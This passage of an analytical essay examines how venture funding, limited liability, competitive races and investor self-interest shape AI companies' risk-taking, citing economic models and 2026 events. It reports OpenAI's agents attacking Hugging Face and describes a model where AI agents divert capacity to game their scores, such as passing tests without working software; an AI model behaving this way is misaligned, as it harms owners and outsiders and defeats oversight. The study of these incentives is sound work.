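Venture capital funds buy stakes in young companies and expect most of them to fail, so a few enormous successes have to pay for everything else. Pension funds, universities and rich families supply most of the money. The fund's managers commonly keep about 20% of the profits, plus an annual fee, but don't repay the same share of the losses.

In an invented example, a fund pays $100 million for a stake in an AI company. The stake has a 10% chance of returning $5 billion, fifty times its cost. There is a 5% chance that the company causes a catastrophe that does $5 trillion of harm to outsiders and makes the stake worthless. In the remaining 85% of cases, the company fails without hurting anybody.

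| Outcome (all figures invented) | Chance | Fund | Outsiders | Fund and outsiders together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 10% | +$4.9 billion | 0 | +$4.9 billion |
| Harmless failure | 85% | −$0.1 billion | 0 | −$0.1 billion |
| Catastrophe | 5% | −$0.1 billion | −$5,000 billion | −$5,000.1 billion |
| Average | | +$0.4 billion | −$250 billion | −$249.6 billion |

The fund expects to make $400 million on an outlay of $100 million, so it should invest. Its figures would be the same whether the catastrophe did $5 million of harm or killed everyone except the fund's managers and clients. If extra safety work turned every catastrophe into a harmless failure but reduced the chance of success from 10% to 9%, the fund's average profit would fall by $50 million. The fund would therefore have a reason to oppose the work, even though outsiders would be $250 billion better off on average.

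The example leaves out the benefits of success to customers, patients and the company's other shareholders. These groups would need to gain about $2.5 trillion from a success for the project to be worthwhile for society. That is far more than anyone should expect from an ordinary start-up, though the greatest optimists about AI would expect even more. The replaceability argument also applies, since another investor might have bought the stake on the same terms.

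The managers have a stronger incentive to back long shots than their clients do. A $100 million stake that is certain to double and one with a 4% chance of returning fiftyfold both return $200 million on average. If the stake is the fund's only investment, managers who keep 20% of the profits get $20 million from the safe stake and an average of $39.2 million from the long shot, while their clients' average profit falls from $80 million to $60.8 million. In practice a fund holds many stakes, so losses on some reduce the profit the managers share, and a manager with a bad record will struggle to raise another fund. These restraints protect the clients but not people outside the fund.

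The fund reduces its risk further by owning many companies. With twenty independent stakes like the one in the table, it has an 88% chance of at least one success, and a single success returns two and a half times what all twenty cost. But the public's risk grows with each company, and the chance of at least one catastrophe among the twenty is 64%. A founder can't spread his risk this way because he can't run twenty companies.

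Few funds, if any, own twenty companies that could each do $5 trillion of harm, and the example fits early backers much better than people who buy shares in the leading AI companies now. A fiftyfold return on Anthropic's offer price would require the company to be worth about $75 trillion. Investors who bought shares in the offering can hope for only a much smaller multiple, though they still can't lose more than they paid.

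### How much deterrence is left

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, wrote in 2026 that "market actors do not have great incentives to protect against catastrophic risks". He imagined an attacker using an Anthropic model for a cyberattack that did $5 trillion of damage. Anthropic was worth $800 billion at the time, so a lawsuit for the full amount would bankrupt it long before the damage was covered. Ball concluded that a company has little incentive to spend money today to avoid such harm. He is not hostile to the industry. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, he discussed his work on the US government's AI Action Plan and announced that he was joining OpenAI to build a policy team.

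In *AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design*, Baker (2026) quotes Ball's passage and agrees about the structure, but objects to "little incentive". Baker argues that a company that could lose everything has a very large incentive, though a smaller one than society needs. Baker assumes that an $800 billion company would be bankrupt after $400 billion of claims, because much of its value is goodwill. If the $5 trillion event has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, preventing it is worth $500 million to society and $40 million to the company.

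A company with less than a tenth of society's stake in safety can still spend more than a third of what society would want, because the first safety measures usually do the most good. When Baker assumes that each further dollar buys less safety, the company chooses to spend $13.3 million, while society would want it to spend $35.2 million. The result depends on an invented curve relating spending to safety, and it assumes that the company knows the odds and acts on them.

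The fund in the table seems to have no incentive to avoid catastrophes because they happen only in cases where it would have lost its money anyway. If they happened to companies that would otherwise have succeeded, avoiding them would be worth $250 million to the fund on average and $250 billion to outsiders. Investors would then have a real reason to care about safety, but it would be a thousand times too small to reflect the harm to others. This case may be closer to the truth for frontier AI, since the most capable models are both the most profitable and the most dangerous.

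A scandal can also destroy a company's value long before a court awards damages, as customers leave, staff resign and governments intervene. For harms that a company could survive, this may well make shareholders more careful than lawsuits alone would. But once the harm is big enough to wipe the company out, the scandal adds no further deterrent, since a share price can't fall below zero.

Investors don't always punish a scandal severely, either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet in December, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation nearly 50% higher than in May. The incident may have hurt OpenAI somewhat, but its growth evidently mattered more to investors.

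### Owners who hold the whole economy

Unlike a venture fund, a pension fund typically owns small parts of thousands of companies, so a catastrophe caused by AI would also damage its investments in banks, supermarkets and airlines. It therefore seems to have a strong reason to want AI companies to be careful.

The formula for the risk threshold, G / (G + L), shows roughly how much this helps. Suppose an AI company worth $800 billion would gain $1 trillion from a successful project, while a catastrophe would destroy it and do $5 trillion of harm elsewhere, half of it to other companies. An investor who owns 1% of the AI company and nothing else stands to gain $10 billion or lose $8 billion, so his threshold is 56%. A pension fund that owns 1% of every company stands to gain the same $10 billion but lose $33 billion, so its threshold is 23%. For society, leaving aside benefits to customers,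 the threshold is 15%.

So diversification can remove most of the gap when the damage falls on other companies, but less of it when the damage falls on people's health, freedom or lives, which are not part of a share portfolio. The pension fund's members would suffer that damage too, but its managers may consider only financial returns. A fund that sold its AI shares in protest would usually sell them to a less worried investor.

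A recent economic model shows a deeper problem with the reply. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which households own every firm and so bear all the losses. In the model, they can still invest too much in AI, because each investor treats the danger to the whole economy as unaffected by their own decision.

In the model each firm buys AI capacity, A, and hands it to an AI agent. The agent uses an amount a for productive work and diverts the rest, b, to a task that raises its score without helping the owner, such as passing a software test without writing software that works. It splits the capacity to maximise

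m × profit(a) + score(b)

where m is the share of profits that owners can expect to keep after allowing for a loss that hits everybody. If X is the total capacity that agents divert across the economy, the chance of that loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is.

Ordinary prices limit diversion somewhat. When agents divert more, firms need fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful work becomes more profitable. The risk of a shared loss encourages diversion, because the loss destroys profits but doesn't affect the agent's score. Depending on the numbers, the same economy can settle at a low or a high level of diversion.

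Pinter identifies three reasons why private investment can exceed the social optimum:

- When all firms expand their AI capacity, they compete for workers and push up wages. This makes useful AI work less profitable, so agents divert more of the new capacity than any one investor expected.
- The extra diversion raises the risk of a shared loss, which lowers the expected reward from useful work and leads to still more diversion.
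- A shared loss destroys income for everyone, and each investor ignores his own small contribution to its probability.

In the one-sector version of the model, all three push investment too high as long as agents divert something and the feedback from risk isn't strong enough to sustain itself. In Pinter's numerical example, investors choose one unit of capacity, where the marginal cost is 0.200 but the marginal value to society is only 0.141. The best amount for society is about 0.86 units. People would be better off if everyone cut capacity slightly, but no single firm has a reason to do so.

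The result can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose one makes software and the other devices, and consumers need both. More AI capacity in the device sector produces more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software agents then return some diverted capacity to useful work. In Pinter's main example, the software agents divert about 61% of their capacity and the device agents about 0.25%, so the improvement in software outweighs the extra diversion in devices. A small expansion of the device sector raised welfare in 25 of the 27 combinations of reward settings he tried. The reversal disappears if consumers can easily substitute one product for the other.

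This model is good support for the claim that investors can take too much risk even when they own the whole economy, but weaker support for the claim that they prefer extreme bets. Its investors overinvest because nobody coordinates them, not because they are reckless, have venture-style contracts, or are protected by limited liability. The model also doesn't show that the problem is large today. Pinter asked four AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied a 0.1% to 1.3% yearly chance of a shared loss, with little amplification from the feedback. Two of the more pessimistic scenarios they supplied implied about 68% and 83%. These figures are based on chatbots' guesses, and Pinter presents them as exploratory.

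### What investors can influence

Investors have limited power inside the leading companies. Whitehead (2026) argues in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic have all departed from the usual rules that stop an individual from gaining unchecked control. Shareholders who became frightened could therefore do little to slow these companies.

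Investors have the most power when they decide which companies get money. A founder who plans to spend three years on safety research before selling anything will find it harder to raise billions than a rival who promises a product next spring. By preferring the faster plan, investors favor founders who take more risk, even if they never ask for recklessness.

AI investors and executives also try to shape the law. Leading the Future, a group of political committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It campaigns for a single national set of AI rules in the United States and against state laws it considers burdensome. Lighter rules would be worth a lot to people with large AI holdings, but they would also appeal to anyone who sincerely believes that regulation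 will delay useful technology or help China, so we can't infer the donors' motives from the donations alone.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Anthropic's shareholders have the same limited liability as OpenAI's, so that alone can't explain why money from the two companies' leaders went to opposing campaigns.

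## The case that competition, not character, drives the risk

Leaders who pay for opposing campaigns on AI law are still building the same kind of system at much the same speed. One explanation is that competition leaves them little choice. If a company slows down alone, its customers and engineers can move to a rival, and the rival builds the dangerous system anyway. On this view, the leaders' personal stakes hardly matter, because a decent person with no shares and no ambition would probably make the same choices in their position.

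Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, organised the March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In September 2023 he told the Guardian that many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a race to the bottom, in which no company could pause alone. His account, like Stuart Russell's similar one, rests on private conversations.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made this claim publicly by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everybody down at once. Leo Gao, who works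 at OpenAI, went further, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

### Somebody else would build it

In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian members of parliament that companies build what they fear partly because they reason, "If we don't do it, somebody else will". He also named the desire to make "tons of money", so he doesn't think competition explains everything.

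Leaders usually add that careful developers should be at the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he said that a company that built AI carefully could reduce the overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

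This is the replaceability argument, which is not specific to AI. A person should judge an action by the difference it makes, so she has to compare doing the work with refusing and being replaced. Let R be the chance of catastrophe if she takes part and R₀ the chance if she doesn't. She adds only R − R₀ to the risk. A founder who puts R at 20% and R₀ at 19.5% believes he adds half a percentage point. If his replacement would be more careless, R₀ is higher than R, and he lowers the risk by taking part.

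The argument depends on how accurate the estimate of R₀ is. It requires that somebody else be ready to do the same work about as soon, which is much more likely for one engineer among thousands than for a founder who can raise tens of billions of dollars. The founder also has to consider whether his company makes its competitors move faster. Amodei concedes in the sequel that "being ahead also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic has still done more good than harm.

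Some people reject the comparison. They would say that a doctor who assists at a torture session does wrong even if another doctor is waiting to take over. But even someone who accepts the comparison can't use it to defend the race as a whole. Each of five companies may be right that the other four would continue without it, but the race would end if all five stopped. So a leader who sincerely relies on the argument should want an agreement that binds his rivals too.

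### Why rivals cut back on safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*, first circulated in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, which is the probability that its AI turns out safe. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each rival, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everybody.

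Suppose there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is. The stronger team is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The weaker team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It will do so if that is worth more to it than a win by the stronger team:

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

which rearranges to

s > Δ / e

The stronger team therefore loses the race if it chooses more safety than Δ / e. If its lead (Δ) is 0.3 and enmity is complete (e = 1), it chooses 30% safety and runs a 70% risk of catastrophe. If the teams minded losing half as much (e = 0.5), it could choose 60% safety. Without a rival it would choose 100%, so all of the danger comes from the race.

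Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when there are more teams or when teams have more information. Teams take more care when they know less about their own and their rivals' progress.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a different conclusion about how the number of companies affects risk. In his model, every company ends up with a product to sell, and the most reckless company sets the level of danger for all of them. A more careful company loses business without making anybody safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match the most reckless one. A single developer would be safer, but two rivals can be worse than five, because a small loosening is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors. The results differ partly because only the winner's safety matters in Armstrong's model. Neither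 model is close enough to the real industry to establish whether adding one more company would raise or lower the risk.

They agree that good intentions give limited protection. Polborn shows that if a technical lead is almost certain to decide the winner, every competitor drops all restrictions, even when they value winning at a tiny fraction of what they would lose in a catastrophe.

### How a shared catastrophe drops out of the choice

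It seems natural to expect that a large enough danger would stop the race by itself. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it wouldn't. His paper, first circulated in December 2025, has two players who can each deploy a human-level AI. Let π be the chance that the AI is safe, V the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, and D the loss that each player suffers in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first can expect

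π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

and the player who comes second can expect

−(1 − π) × D

The catastrophe appears in both lines because it harms both players, whoever causes it. A player's gain from going first is the first line minus the second, so the catastrophe cancels out and leaves π × V − I. The table shows this for an invented prize of 100, a deployment cost of 10 and a 90% chance that the AI is safe.

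| Company A's average payoff | If a catastrophe costs each company nothing | If it costs each 1,000 | If it costs each 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A deploys first | 80 | −20 | −920 |
| B deploys first | 0 | −100 | −1,000 |
| A's advantage from going first | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Neither ever deploys | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Company B's payoffs are the same with the names swapped. If each company would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, A expects to lose 20 by deploying and would much rather that neither company did. But it deploys because it expects to lose 100 if B goes first.

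Tan calls this the "suicide region", the range of prizes for which a player deploys even though he expects to end up worse off. With a catastrophe of 1,000, the range runs from a prize of about 11 to about 122. With a catastrophe of 10,000, it runs from 11 to about 1,122. A greater danger therefore widens the range without slowing players down.

The result depends on leaving out the bottom row, because Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will deploy if the player doesn't. If A and B could both hold back for good, and trusted each other to do so, A would compare −20 with 0 and wait. Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who modelled the stage before a race begins, found that cooperation can be stable when the cost of disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Fear of disaster could therefore keep two companies from starting a race even if it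 couldn't stop one already under way.

Tan also assumes that the AI is equally likely to be safe whoever deploys it, and that holding back doesn't make the rival more careful. Suppose instead that B felt less pressure when A held back, so it tested for longer and raised the chance of a safe AI from 90% to 99%. If a catastrophe meant a loss of 1,000, A would expect to lose 10 by waiting and 20 by deploying, so it would wait.

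The winner-takes-all assumption is also doubtful, at least so far. Anthropic entered the market after OpenAI and has done extremely well. If the second company got half the prize, neither would gain anything by going first. Tan's assumption makes more sense for a final step to superintelligence if that step would give one company or country lasting control over the others, but nobody knows whether it would.

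*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes another race model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, with four possible outcomes: both players race, both pause, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other will cheat, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The outcome depends on how far apart the players are, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be and how sure they are that the prize exists. So competition can force people to race, but a leader who says it has forced him needs to show that he is in that kind of race.

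### The call to slow down together

On September 12, 2026, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave the industry a chance to show whether it would slow down if everybody did. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and worried that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months.

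He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside the company with nearly as much access as employees have. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some agreements between competitors could break antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

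Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the heads of the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators as well. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, Hassabis said Amodei's essay pointed "towards the right path forward" but that details still had to be worked out. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but insisted that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

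This is what we would expect if competition had been holding these leaders back. But endorsing an essay requires no sacrifice, and Musk didn't commit to any particular policy. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* pointed out that he also has a business interest in Anthropic's success, because it is a major customer for his data centres.

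Others rejected Amodei's plan or distrusted him. *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express reported that the investor David Sacks questioned Amodei's motives. President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" within three days. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but objected that Amodei's company was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* in The American Conservative argued that the rules would protect large companies from new competitors. A leading company does have a selfish reason to want everybody to slow down, and Amodei said that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage.

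Anthropic's later actions are better evidence than the endorsements. By the end of November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. It had also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, according to Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and that the wait could get longer.

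These steps are hard to reconcile with the idea that a company can't restrain itself at all unless its rivals do too. OpenAI had also paused training of its latest model for a little over two weeks that summer. But the delays are short. In the sequel to his essay, Amodei suggested a law that might require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He is therefore asking all companies to wait at least four times as long as he has made Anthropic wait on its own. This could be because he thinks Anthropic would lose its lead if it alone waited longer, or because a long wait is easier to propose than to accept.

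Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, praised the companies for giving evaluators any access, but said they had not fully kept their commitment to employee-like access, partly because they have intellectual property to hide.

Tan predicted that a "warning shot", a disaster short of extinction, would not slow the race because the winner would still take everything. The Hugging Face attack was a small warning shot, since nobody was hurt. It helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, and some modest delays followed, so Tan's prediction looks too strong. But nobody has yet shown that the industry as a whole has slowed.

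Mowshowitz also relays a question from the blogger Scott Alexander that gets closer to Amodei's motives: would he support an indefinite pause if it included everybody? Amodei has said that stopping or pausing is both "infeasible and undesirable", and gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. Only the first reason is about competition. If the other two are enough for him, competition doesn't explain why Anthropic builds AI, though it may explain how fast.

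### Why it still matters who leads

In the simplest race models everybody agrees about the odds. Real leaders disagree, and each tends to think his own company is the careful one. Tan adds this to his model and finds that going first becomes more attractive by

D × (π_self − π_rival)

which he calls the "saviour premium". In the table's middle case, a leader who thinks his own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and his rival's has 85% gains another 50 by going first, on top of the original 80. With a catastrophe ten times as large he gains another 500. The more he fears a catastrophe, the harder he races.

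By the same formula, a leader in the middle case would also prefer his rival to win if he thought the rival's AI was more than eight percentage points safer than his own. Saying so publicly would be good evidence that he cared more about safety than about being in charge. Tan reads statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman as claims to be safer than their rivals, which can't all be true.

Honest disagreement can be dangerous even without competition. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed that when several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose a project is worth −1 to the world. Each leader estimates its value with an error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. A single leader wrongly proceeds 16% of the time. With five leaders who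 err independently, at least one proceeds 58% of the time, even though all of them mean well and nobody gains from being first.

If one of the five leaders overrates the project by 1 on average, he goes ahead half the time, and the chance that at least one of them does rises from 58% to 75%. If he instead underrates it by 1 on average, the chance falls only to 51%. A rash founder therefore adds more danger than a cautious one removes, which weakens the case for joining the race in order to be the cautious one.

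These figures overstate the problem if leaders make the same mistakes. AI executives read the same research and hire from the same small group of people, and if their errors were identical, the chance would stay at 16%. If the project were good for the world, having more independent leaders would also make it more likely that someone went ahead with it. The curse is a reason to worry about the most optimistic leader, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

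In Polborn's model, the same person has even more influence. Every company matches the level of caution that the most reckless one will accept, whatever the others would prefer. The claim that anyone in the leader's position would do the same may therefore be true of four companies out of five and false of the fifth. Replacing the fifth company's leader could change how all five behave.

People have also set limits on risk during a race. During the Second World War, scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, said he would not proceed if the chance were more than about three in a million, although he believed Nazi Germany might build a bomb first. The calculated risk was slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn, who recounts the episode, calls such precision "pure fantasy", but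 Compton was still willing to lose the race if the risk seemed too high.

### Did the people who blame the race start it?

Competition is a poor excuse for founders who created it by starting new companies because they distrusted the existing ones. OpenAI's leaders debated cooperating with rivals early in the company's life, so at least some of them saw an alternative. If Polborn is right that one developer is safer than two, whoever started the second serious company did the most damage, though his model leaves out the danger of giving the first so much power. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the present, arguing that when Anthropic races to superintelligence, it induces others to race.

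Amodei replies that Anthropic also draws other companies towards better behaviour, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". In the sequel he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is his own recollection. He also says in a footnote that the method still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. That weakens the case for leading, since a company in second place could set an example while speeding up the field less.

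A simpler reply is that it no longer matters who started the race, because the rivals now exist and each leader has to decide what to do next. This is reasonable advice for somebody already running a company. But anybody who starts a race can say the same a few years later, so it can't justify the decision to start one, or the next founder's decision to enter. The reply also depends on the race being fixed, but each new model gives rivals another reason to hurry.

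Krueger accepts that the leaders are sincerely frightened but thinks they are wrong to believe they are trapped. In his view, they want something to defuse the race but don't believe anything can. He argues that the most advanced AI needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of energy, so governments could slow everybody down by restricting access to them. If he is right, binding rules could free the leaders from the race they complain about, and those who then opposed such rules could no longer blame their rivals for it.

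## The case that the benefits are shared and the warnings are self-interested

Some people oppose binding rules without claiming to be trapped in a race. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wants companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they like, because he thinks nearly all of the benefit will go to the public. He also suspects that many people who warn of catastrophe profit from the alarm. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. The economist Dean Baker shares the suspicion but thinks a company whose product could do immense harm should close.

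### How much innovators keep

Andreessen (2023) argues in *Why AI Will Save the World* that greed leads the owner of a new technology to share its benefits, because the owner gets richest by selling it to as many people as possible. Elon Musk planned to sell an expensive sports car first and use the money to build cheaper cars, and he became the richest man in the world. Andreessen expects AI companies to cut their prices for the same reason, leaving their customers with most of the value.

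Four months later, Andreessen (2023) put a number on this in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He wrote that creators of technology keep only about 2% of its economic value and the other 98% goes to society, which makes innovation "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". If that is right, a founder's fortune is small compared with what everyone else gains from the technology.

The figure comes from a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total gain from innovation in American business outside farming since the Second World War, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. Innovators keep about 7% of the gain at first. Their extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as competitors catch up, while customers go on benefiting. In a simplified version of the calculation,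 where the total gain stays the same every year and r is the rate at which we discount the future, the innovator's share is

7% × r / (r + 20%)

which comes to about 2.2% when r is 9%.

Nordhaus used the estimate to ask whether the boom in internet shares was justified. In his example, "new economy" firms produce 5% of national output and their productivity growth jumps from 5% to 15% a year. If they could keep 90% of the resulting gain, their shares would rise by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 2.2%, hardly any of that rise would be justified. The same reasoning is awkward for people who invest in AI, including Andreessen, because a 2% share would benefit the public at the expense of anyone who has bought shares in a trillion-dollar company.

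The estimate is also an average over half a century of mostly ordinary improvements in one country, and a particular company could keep a much larger or smaller share. It measures how people divided the benefits of technologies that worked, so it doesn't show who would bear the harm from one that ended in catastrophe.

### What a small share does to the risk threshold

Suppose a project brings the world a benefit B if it succeeds and a harm H if it ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance of catastrophe. A developer who gets a share k of the benefit and bears a share h of the harm will go ahead when

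k × (1 − p) × B > h × p × H

Society should want the project when its expected benefit, (1 − p) × B, is larger than its expected harm, p × H. The developer and society agree if his share of the benefit, k, equals his share of the harm, h. If k is smaller than h, he turns down some projects that society should want, and if k is larger, he accepts some that society should refuse. So we can't tell from Andreessen's 2% alone whether developers are too bold, because that also depends on how much of the harm they would bear.

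Suppose a company is worth $1.1 trillion, as Anthropic is at its offer price, and would keep 2.2% of the benefit from its next model. If the model caused a disaster costing $16 trillion, the estimate quoted earlier for the coronavirus pandemic in the United States, and courts took everything the company had, it would bear about 7% of the harm. That is three times its share of the benefit, so the company would be more cautious than society should want. This is economists' usual worry that inventors do too little, and it supports Andreessen. But the two shares become equal at a harm of $50 trillion, and above that the company would be too bold. For human extinction, its share of the benefit would far exceed the share of the harm it could pay for.

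The 50:1 ratio also compares a company with all of society, whereas a founder compares his own gain with his own loss. If $1.1 trillion were 2.2% of the total benefit from Anthropic's work, everybody else would get about $49 trillion, or $6,100 for each of eight billion people. Dario Amodei would lose his life in an extinction like everybody else, but his shares were worth $19.7 billion, more than three million times that average.

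That comparison exaggerates the difference in motive, since extra money means little to a billionaire. But a much smaller gap is enough to change how much risk a person will accept. In the earlier example, the founder's gain was only 25 times the ordinary person's, and his threshold was 20% instead of 1%.

Andreessen's argument would be stronger if it rested on medicine. If AI produces a cure for a cancer, a founder with that cancer gains about as much as any other patient. The more of AI's value comes from longer and healthier lives, the closer the founder's threshold for acceptable risk is to everyone else's, and the more risk both should accept. Andreessen does say that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He blames the precautionary principle, the idea that new technologies should be held back until shown to be safe, for blocking nuclear power and causing enormous suffering.

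Andreessen is right that refusing a risk can kill people too, and Nick Bostrom has made a more careful case for moving fast that also counts the danger. Andreessen mostly leaves the danger out because he thinks AI has no desires and won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He accepts that AI will make it easier for bad people to do bad things, which could include engineering a pandemic. His optimism therefore depends much more on his estimate of p than on Nordhaus's 50:1 ratio. The ratio isn't needed to justify building AI if p is close to zero, and it isn't enough to show that the public would agree to it if p is 10%.

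The 2% figure may also be wrong for AI. Dean Baker (2026), in *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can't earn the trillion-dollar revenues they need because cheap Chinese models can do most of the same work. Users can download these models and run them on their own computers. Baker writes that the top American models cost $2 to $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input, compared with $0.07 to $2 for the leading Chinese ones. He took these prices from Google's Gemini system, so they are only a rough guide. If Baker is right, Andreessen is right about who gets the benefits, and both men would have to conclude that founders' shares are overvalued.

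A company that reached superintelligence first might keep a far larger share. Andreessen's prediction assumes that AI companies "have to function in a free market", where competition forces prices down. If the winner could stop its rivals from catching up, its profits might never shrink. In the simplified calculation above, that alone would raise the innovator's share from 2.2% to 7%, and a company without serious rivals could probably keep more than 7% from the start.

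### Who profits from a warning

Andreessen also offers an explanation for why people who build AI warn about its dangers. He divides campaigners for new restrictions into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. The Baptists sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, while the bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally. He accepts that AI's Baptists mean what they say. Its Bootleggers, he says, are chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors.

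He thinks the Bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example is American banking reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Reformers meant it to fix the problem of banks that were "too big to fail", but those banks are now much larger.

In July 2023 Andreessen said on a podcast that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", but a spokesperson for his firm declined to tell Fortune (2023) which companies he meant. OpenAI fitted the description best. Fortune (2023) had reported that June that Altman recommended licences for AI systems beyond a certain capability, although he also said he opposed regulatory capture, in which wealthy companies design rules that only they can meet.

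Another motive on Andreessen's list is the wish to seem important. When Robert Oppenheimer expressed remorse about nuclear weapons, the mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have replied, "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." People who warn that their work might destroy the world also imply that it is important. A founder could have this motive even after giving away all his shares.

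Andreessen is less careful about people outside the companies. He says professional AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that we should judge their statements accordingly. Alan Jacobs, a scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, points out that one of its links for this charge leads to Stanford researchers who found many benefits of AI along with some causes for concern. The same standard applies to Andreessen's optimism, since he shares in the profits of funds that own AI companies.

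*The Big Whine* (Baker, 2026), written in September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, argues that Musk, Altman and Amodei should shut their companies down if they believe their own warnings. Dean Baker imagines a fertilizer company that discovers its product could give millions of people cancer, issues a warning and keeps making it "by the truckload". He doesn't rule out extinction, but he thinks smaller disasters are much more likely, such as an AI system that destroys a bank's records or takes over a city's traffic lights. Lawsuits would bankrupt the company responsible, so he suspects that the three men want the government to protect them from liability. He adds that a warning advertises a very powerful product to investors who are becoming sceptical. The AI Now Institute makes a related point about companies' promises that their technology will transform society, which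 it says are central to their pitch for investment.

These motives are all plausible, but they predict different behaviour, so we can check them separately.

The evidence for the liability motive is thin. Baker says only that the leaders "presumably" want protection, and none of the three steps Amodei had just proposed would protect companies from lawsuits. Warnings can also make a company's legal position worse. By giving a 25% chance of things going really badly, Amodei has made it easier for the advocacy groups suing Anthropic to argue that the company knew of the danger. But a company that fails to disclose a serious risk in a share prospectus can face claims from its own shareholders, so the warnings there tell us little about what anybody believes.

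The evidence on favourable rules is mixed. Companies that wanted a cartel should have welcomed strict regulation. Altman did ask for licences in 2023, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a Californian bill with binding safety rules, which the governor vetoed in 2024. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Mowshowitz's *AI #191* described it as similar to but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, another proposed AI law. Self-interest could explain this, but as a preference for lighter rules rather than a wish for a cartel. Anthropic may also have thought that a weaker bill was more likely to pass.

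### Do companies sell more by frightening people?

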